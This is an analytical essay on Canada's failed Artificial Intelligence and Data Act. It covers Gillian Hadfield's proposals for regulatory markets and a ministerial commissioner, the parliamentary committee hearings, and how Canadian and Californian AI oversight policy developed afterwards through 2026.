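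Canada already takes part in one of Clark and Hadfield's more hopeful examples. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report. Government staff observe some audits to check the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. That growth shows that manufacturers liked the program, but it is little evidence that devices became safer, which Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge. The auditors also apply standards that governments have chosen, so they have less room to be lenient than a regulator that writes its own rules.

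The reply works best where officials can count the outcome, as they can with car accidents, and is much weaker for rare disasters. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, private regulators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Years might pass without an attack whether the testing was strict or careless, so government experts would have to judge the quality of the tests directly. Those experts would need to understand attacks on AI models about as well as the private regulators they license. A shortage of such people in government was one of the main reasons for proposing regulatory markets, and Hadfield and Clark concede that the scheme would ease it but not end it.

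They also concede that a field with only two or three AI developers could not support several competing regulators. Revoking a regulator's licence is a weak threat when it has no competitors, because its clients would have nowhere to go. They suggest limits on market share, but these would not create more clients. In a market of Canada's size, this could have been a problem in many fields unless private regulators already licensed abroad were willing to come.

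Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled the incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt the strategies that do best. Each private regulator chooses between expensive testing and cheap testing that detects nothing. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to spend money on safety. Without government incentives, regulators choose cheap testing, and giving them all an equal subsidy doesn't change that. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, because companies behave well under a strict regulator and leave it nobody to catch. A regular payment works better if the government withholds it whenever a regulator misses something it should have found.

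The model assigns companies to regulators rather than letting them choose, so it shows that regulators can profit from careless regulation even when they aren't competing to be lenient. It also gives Hadfield some support. When the risks of AI were uncertain, regulatory markets with the right payments balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did. But the brief mentions no such payments, only fees from the regulated companies, and the government has to be good at noticing what private regulators miss. Clark and Hadfield's reply correctly describes what a regulatory market needs, but it gives no assurance that a government will provide it, and the brief did not tell the committee how much would depend on that.

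### Licensed private oversight in American states

The idea has since gained some support. Hadfield and Clark cite a January 2024 essay in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, favours a market in AI testing companies. The closest legislation is California's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), under the March 2025 version the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and certification by one of them would have given an AI product's developer civil immunity for harm. This combined Hadfield's two remedies. Developers would not have had to buy certification, but the safe harbour would have given them a strong reason to.

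Legislators then removed most of that incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that successive versions of the bill reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut in court. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and the bill texts show that a Senate committee held the bill in May 2025 and that amendments the following January removed the presumption as well. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks.

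A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. The official summary of SB 813 contains no requirement that developers hire a verification organization, so California has begun to build a licensing system without the guaranteed customers that Hadfield thought would attract investment.

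Illinois has created customers for private oversight of AI companies. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that a law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Hadfield had a broader service in mind, in which private regulators would decide what companies must do as well as check what they do.

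Hadfield offered regulatory markets as a remedy for a two-year delay, but they would probably not have produced Canada's first rules any sooner, though they might have made later updates faster. Canada would have needed to consult on the outcomes it wanted, build a licensing system and wait for competing private regulators to appear in each field before it could require anyone to buy their services. California has allowed about sixteen months to set up its system of verification organizations and almost twenty-eight months for its register of auditors.

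### A commissioner under the minister

AIDA let the minister choose an ISED official as commissioner and decide which powers to delegate. Hadfield defended this arrangement. Many enforcement decisions that look technical set some people's economic and social interests against other people's, and Hadfield thought an elected government should answer for them. A commissioner inside the department could also work closely with the government as the technology changed, an argument ISED made in its companion document. Hadfield also feared that an independent commissioner would concentrate on "hypothetical AI harms" and neglect the benefits of AI.

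The brief recommended leaving the bill as it was. If Parliament made the office independent anyway, Hadfield wanted its mandate to include promoting innovation and the use of AI as well as reducing harm. At the January 2024 hearing, Hadfield was less firmly opposed to independence.

The critics thought ISED was already too focused on promoting industry. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, had called in November 2022 for a commissioner who would be an independent agent of Parliament, and for an independent tribunal to impose penalties. Brandusescu and Sieber (2023), in *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, pointed out that ISED's mandate is to make Canadian industry more productive and competitive. They compared ISED to Japan's nuclear safety agency before the Fukushima accident, which both promoted and regulated nuclear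 power and was too close to the companies it supervised.

Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, repeated the argument before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 7 December 2023, and proposed redrafting AIDA outside ISED. At the same meeting, a committee member said that 216 of the roughly 300 consultations the minister had held since introducing the bill were with big business and 28 were with academics. Those figures show that ISED was hearing mostly from big business, but they don't prove that it would have been lenient with companies.

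The two sides were partly thinking of different decisions. Deciding which systems count as high-impact is a political question, and AIDA left it to cabinet no matter who the commissioner was. A ruling on whether a company has broken the rules should not depend on how much the minister wants it to invest in Canada. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as ordering a company to stop using a system that poses a serious risk of imminent harm. Because AIDA's rules were so sparse, a commissioner would have had to make many such judgements in the early years, and Hadfield's argument has some force for those.

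An independent commissioner would still have been subject to democratic control. OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024), also signed by two other organizations and several researchers, includes draft clauses modelled on the law that governs the Privacy Commissioner. Cabinet would appoint the AI and Data Commissioner after consulting the party leaders and winning a vote in both houses. The commissioner would serve for seven years and could be dismissed only at the request of both houses. The commissioner would also report annually to Parliament and investigate complaints from the public, for which AIDA had no procedure. The signatories still considered the bill "fundamentally broken" and offered the clauses in case the committee went ahead with it.

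Hadfield cites no independent regulator in Canada that became fixated on harm. The fallback mandate also weakens the case for a ministerial appointee. If a few words in the act can make an independent commissioner weigh benefits, the minister's control is not needed for that purpose. But a duty to promote the use of AI would give the commissioner the same double role that Brandusescu and Sieber criticized in Japan. A duty to consider the costs of enforcement would have met Hadfield's concern without asking a regulator to promote the industry.

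The critics expected a lot from the method of appointment. The SEC is not part of any government department, yet Clark and Hadfield describe it as overwhelmed and say it took little action against rating agencies even after 2008. A commissioner appointed by Parliament but short of staff might have done no better. OpenMedia and the Dais both asked for adequate resources as well.

As a second choice, the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy suggested that cabinet appoint the commissioner after an open selection process, which comes close to a compromise. Canada chooses its Commissioner of Competition this way, and that commissioner's bureau is part of ISED. If the act had set a fixed term and defined powers, a commissioner appointed this way could have worked alongside the department's policy staff and still investigated a company the minister favoured.

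Such protection would have mattered even more if the committee had accepted Hadfield's second recommendation. A regulatory market depends on a public official willing to revoke the licence of a private regulator that is popular with its clients. Clark and Hadfield's own account of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows how hard that can be. A 2012 government investigation had confirmed complaints that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration ignored or overrode their own staff's efforts to hold Boeing accountable. Hadfield would have given the equivalent job in Canada to an official who served at the minister's discretion, in a department meant to help industry grow.

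## From the January 2024 hearing to the death of the bill and after

Three weeks after Hadfield submitted the brief, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry sent INDU the full text of the promised amendments, with a guide explaining them. The January hearing was therefore about a longer and more detailed bill than the one the brief had covered.

### The amendments of 28 November 2023

The amendments set out separate duties for those who supply machine learning models, those who put high-impact systems on the market and those who run them. These duties would apply only once a model or system was on the market or in commercial use, so a company would not have to show compliance during research and development. If a high-impact system caused serious harm, its operator would have to report the incident to the AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the system until it was fixed. The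 operator would have to do the same if only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

A general-purpose system was one designed for use in many fields, including fields its developer had not thought of. The developer of one that generated text, images, audio or video would have to assess impacts, test safeguards and make its best efforts to let people recognize the output as AI-generated, if necessary with free software. A qualified third party would then check the developer's compliance.

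That last duty brought the bill closer to Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets, though Hadfield did not mention it at the hearing. Every developer of a general-purpose system would have had to hire an assessor before release, not only after a suspected breach. However, the assessors would still have applied the government's rules.

The commissioner gained powers in the act itself, instead of depending on what the minister chose to delegate. The commissioner could demand a company's records and audit it on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to. An audit could include entering premises, copying data and testing AI systems. The commissioner could also exchange information with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner, and would have to publish an annual report. But the office would stay inside ISED, although critics had wanted an independent regulator,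 and only the minister could order a company to fix what an audit had found.

Hadfield told the committee that the amendments would give businesses more clarity in the short term but make AIDA less flexible. But the lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) complained in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that regulations would still set all the key obligations, and that Parliament had given no principles to guide them. The text mostly supports Sookman. The amended section 7 requires a developer to assess impacts and reduce risks "in accordance with the regulations", and other duties use similar wording. Parliament would have set the list of duties, but cabinet would have decided most of their content, so AIDA would have lost less flexibility than Hadfield suggested.

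The minister's guide also partly answered the brief's complaint that a list of fields catches harmless software. It promised that a low-risk use within a listed class would need only minimal effort, and it left out medical devices, which Health Canada already reviews. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) replied that the guide had no legal effect and did not limit what the government could regulate, and it wanted much more precise categories in the bill. Civil society groups asked the committee to restart its hearings on AIDA and invite witnesses back to discuss the new text, in a December letter on the website of BCCLA (2023), a civil liberties association in British Columbia.

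### Hadfield's testimony

Hadfield appeared in a personal capacity on 29 January 2024, at meeting 106 of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2024). The official record is dated 11 January because the meeting began that day as an emergency session on cellphone prices, which the chair then suspended.

The brief had asked Parliament to leave the commissioner under the minister. Brad Vis, a Conservative member, asked whether this work belonged in the industry department or in an independent office of Parliament. Hadfield replied that government needed a centre of expertise to coordinate its regulators and that an independent office under Parliament "would be good", but admitted not knowing the available Canadian structures well. Hadfield then repeated the brief's warning about an independent commission charged only with preventing harm.

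Vis pressed the point, asking how one department could both promote and police an industry. Hadfield answered that housing the work in the ministry had seemed "perfectly fine" when the bill was new, almost two years earlier, but that the situation was changing and other places would also need to work on AI. Later, when a member asked about the model registry, Hadfield again left open whether an office under Parliament should run it.

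This was a real softening, but it stopped short of the critics' position. The independent office that Hadfield welcomed would pool expertise, whereas the warning was about an independent body whose only job was preventing harm. Hadfield could have supported such an office and still wanted a minister to control enforcement. At the same hearing, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, proposed a clearer compromise. The regulator would stay in ISED, because it would need many staff and have to coordinate across government, and a new independent parliamentary office would check that ISED did not misuse its power.

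On systemic harm, Hadfield went beyond the brief by describing a near future in which personal AI agents buy, sell, create products and run websites. Hadfield warned that huge numbers of automated actions could upset the balance of financial markets, politics and the courts, even if each product had passed its own safety check. Hadfield told members that "our thinking is still five years ago on this" and proposed that every existing regulator study how AI affects its ability to do its job. A securities regulator would examine whether it could still keep markets liquid and reliable, and a competition authority would examine whether it could still prevent antitrust abuses.

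This proposal is more practical than the brief's plan to widen the definition of a high-impact system. It uses people who already understand the relevant markets, and the government could have started it without waiting for AIDA. For the same reasons, it weakens the case for putting systemic harm into AIDA, unless the regulators turned out to lack the powers to deal with what they found.

Hadfield used facial recognition to illustrate safe harbours after Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party raised its errors and racial bias. A company could qualify by running approved tests or hiring a certified outside firm to verify that its system was equally accurate for different groups. Hadfield also presented the example as a reason not to regulate field by field, since the technology is used everywhere. But the minister's list already covered most biometric identification in any field, which made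 facial recognition one of the uses it handled best.

Hadfield's stronger argument against the list drew on malpractice law, which considers how much harm a particular act could do and does not treat everything in a hospital as dangerous. But courts usually judge this after an injury, when they have facts that a company deciding before release would not have.

Despite these criticisms, Hadfield urged Parliament to pass the bill quickly. When Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal member, asked whether the bill could cope with changing technology, Hadfield did not want to see it "shelved or restarted" but "would have started at a different place", without specifying where. Hadfield called for an agency of some kind and a general framework that could adapt as problems came to light, and so seems to have cared more about creating an institution than about most of the bill's wording.

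### Bailey's objections

Todd Bailey opened the hearing. He was a vice-president of Scale AI, a government-backed group that funds business projects using AI, and he warned members not to base the law on fear. A few minutes later, Hadfield replied that the risks from large models were not "just fear talking". Bailey's more specific objections were answered less fully.

One objection was that certification protects big companies. Hadfield had suggested that government could certify independent organizations to test AI systems, much as OpenAI's own staff test ChatGPT by trying to get it to explain how to build a bomb. Bailey answered that certifying OpenAI's tool would be "great for OpenAI", because smaller competitors would find it harder to enter the market. Hadfield did not respond directly. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked next whether the registry would be a commercial risk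 for innovators, and Hadfield said the government would keep the information secret. That answer addressed the theft of trade secrets but not the cost of compliance.

Bailey slightly misdescribed the proposal, since Hadfield wanted to certify the testers, who could also sell their services to small companies. The objection still holds, because a test that costs the same for everyone takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Hadfield did not estimate what testing would cost.

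Bailey also predicted that developers would keep their models just below any size threshold. Some companies probably would, but those competing to build the most capable models have a strong reason to exceed it, as many later did with the EU's threshold. Bailey argued more convincingly that small models can do some of the same harm as large ones, perhaps more. The registry design that Hadfield co-wrote later in 2024 partly addressed this problem by setting a much lower threshold for models that specialize in dangerous fields.

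Bailey did not want to drop AIDA either. According to openparliament.ca, Bailey called the approach to high-impact systems "a good start" that needed some rewording. Both witnesses thought the health care class was too broad. Bailey believed better drafting would fix it, while Hadfield thought no list of fields would last. Bailey also wanted AIDA separated from the privacy acts so that it could be studied properly, and complained that AI businesses made up only 5% of the committee's witnesses.

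### Systemic harm, two days later

On 31 January, the Liberal MP Viviane Lapointe asked Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, about Hadfield's point on financial markets. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Papernot said he was not an expert in finance and talked about transparency. He said it is very hard to work out how an AI system uses old market data to make a prediction, and that a company's explanation may have little to do with how the system made it. He compared this to greenwashing.

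Lapointe then asked how the law could keep up with such harms. Papernot recommended learning from aerospace, which has a thorough process for reporting errors found in service, so that engineers can fix them and legislators can respond. Andrew Clement, another Toronto professor, pointed out that everyone knows when a plane crashes, but the damage from a faulty digital system spreads across many people and is hard to trace.

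Hadfield was worried about interactions among many models, whereas Papernot's answer was about why a single model is hard to understand. Even a fully transparent trading system could help cause a crash. An error-reporting scheme might still reveal early signs of trouble, and the minister's amendments contained the beginnings of one. But the guide's examples of serious harm were death and bodily injury, so it was unclear whether a sudden fall in the stock market would have had to be reported.

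### The privacy tribunal and the stalled committee

The committee moved on to clause-by-clause study in 2024 and stalled on privacy law. *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*, published on openparliament.ca, shows members arguing over the privacy tribunal in Part 2 of the bill.

Officials from the industry department defended the tribunal as faster than the existing system. The Privacy Commissioner could investigate a company but not order it to change. If the company ignored the findings, the commissioner had to go to court and prove the case from the beginning. The commissioner had lost such a case against Facebook in 2023. Bill C-27 would let the commissioner issue orders and recommend fines. A company could appeal to a tribunal of six members, three of them experienced in privacy law, which would defer to the commissioner on many points. A court could then review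 only whether the tribunal had acted reasonably.

Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, thought the tribunal would weaken the commissioner. He cited a witness who expected companies to wait for the tribunal rather than negotiate. He also asked why the commissioner could not impose fines directly, as Quebec's privacy regulator does. The officials replied that Quebec's regulator has its own adjudicators, so its system is much like the one they proposed. They also warned that removing the tribunal would mean reworking other parts of the bill.

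None of this concerned AI, but AIDA was in clause 39, after both privacy acts, and the committee apparently never reached it. A disagreement about privacy appeals held up the minister's amendments, the safe harbours and the registry. Separating AIDA from the rest of the bill, as Bailey suggested, would at least have let the committee schedule it separately.

### Why the bill failed

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session and, with it, every government bill that had not passed, including Bill C-27. The law firm DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) noted that Parliament would not return until 24 March and that an election was due by late October. Even if the government had revived the bill, it might not have had time to pass it. The government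 had never published AIDA's regulations.

Blair Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, placed the bill's end in "a historic bout of political turbulence". The timing was unlucky, but the bill was already thirty months old and still in committee. The law firm McInnes Cooper, in Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, pointed to causes in how the government had prepared AIDA, saying there had been no significant consultation with industry or civil society and that the act had come as a surprise inside a bill mainly about privacy. The firm also wanted any future law to fit better with other countries' rules.

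Brandusescu and Sieber's criticism of ISED's double role points to an older problem, which more consultation by the same department would not have solved.

The decision to combine AIDA with privacy reform best explains why the committee never got to it. The weak consultation and ISED's double role help explain why so few people outside government pressed members to hurry. Hadfield was one of the few who did, telling the committee that "we cannot spend another two years talking about this". But the brief's advice might have made the bill harder to pass, because Hadfield wanted to leave more of it to regulations. At the same hearing, Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, objected to a bill that took the power to set limits away from Parliament.

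### Federal policy since 2025

The institute first responded on 11 February with an article by Maggie Arai, *What's Next After AIDA?* (2025). Arai argued that AI governance had not stopped with the bill, because federal legislation was only one part of it. The federal Treasury Board had rules on automated decisions in government, sector regulators could act, and Ontario had passed Bill 194. Canada had also opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024.

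These measures did little to fill the gap that AIDA left in the private sector. Bill 194 sets cybersecurity and AI requirements for Ontario's public sector (Kosa, Jain and Sidhu, *Bill 194*, 2025), and the Treasury Board's rules also apply to government.

Evan Solomon, the AI minister in Prime Minister Mark Carney's government, began with a strategy rather than a bill. Solomon announced a task force on 26 September 2025, according to Mondaq, and the government ran a 30-day public consultation alongside it. ISED asked Canadians how to speed up the safe adoption of AI, build up Canadian companies, strengthen computing infrastructure, and increase public trust and safety. The task force's 28 members submitted nearly 350 pages of advice, which BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* describes as fractured but urgent.

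The government had released its national AI strategy by early June 2026. In Unpublished's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It*, a collection of reactions gathered the day after the release, Attard-Frost doubted that the strategy's approach to regulation would make most Canadians trust AI more.

In late July the government opened another consultation, on transparency, which ran until 23 September. Its topics, as listed in The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026), closely resemble duties the minister had drafted for AIDA almost three years earlier.

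| Topic of the 2026 consultation | Duty in the November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|
| Identifying online interactions with AI | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system if they could mistake it for a person |
| Identifying AI content | Best efforts to make generated content recognizable |
| Public information on what systems can and can't do | Plain-language description of capabilities, limitations and risks |
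| Tracking serious incidents | Incident reports to the commissioner |
| Identifying the activity of AI agents | No specific duty |

The row without a match covers the subject Hadfield raised in January 2024. However, the consultation was about recognizing what agents do, not about their combined effect on a market.

Solomon has also proposed a new regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, as part of a reform of privacy law. According to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), the commission's work would include private-sector privacy and a new Safe Social Media Act. It could issue binding orders and fines of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, the same figures as AIDA's maximum fine for a company that breached its main duties. Solomon promised "billions of dollars in fines", but a 3% fine reaches $1 billion only if the company's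 revenue is above about $33 billion. The commission was still a proposal in September 2026, and it is not a replacement for the AI and Data Commissioner, since nobody has proposed that it enforce AIDA's duties on high-impact systems.

The government has sought international cooperation on the most advanced models. Solomon discussed an AI safety organization with G7 counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The talks followed Carney's conversations with other leaders, The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reported a day later. Jäger's *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (2026) reports that in November Solomon expressed concern about the "frontier of AI" and called Canadians' safety the top priority. None of this creates a general AI law or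 a register of large models.

### The institute's later work

After the hearing, the institute kept working on regulatory markets, the most unusual of Hadfield's ideas. In April 2024 it brought together 33 experts to examine whether such markets could work, and it later published a report on the challenges they identified and the practical steps towards a working scheme. The workshop came too late to help the committee, which had heard about the idea but not how to implement it.

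In October 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute also took up one of the systemic harms that Hadfield had wanted AIDA to cover, holding an event on election security and disinformation with the Dais and Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst, a cybersecurity centre. The institute lists the resulting report, *Future Votes*, among its publications. Its policy team has since written essays on AI and democracy, and other work deals with AI companions and trust in AI.

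In 2026, members of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's leadership signed an open letter on cybersecurity with more than 400 academics from over 30 countries. They called for immediate changes to how companies develop, test and deploy AI, to prevent incidents that could threaten critical infrastructure. Hadfield had named the same threat in the 2023 brief, but the letter was addressed to AI developers and governments worldwide rather than to a Canadian committee considering a bill.
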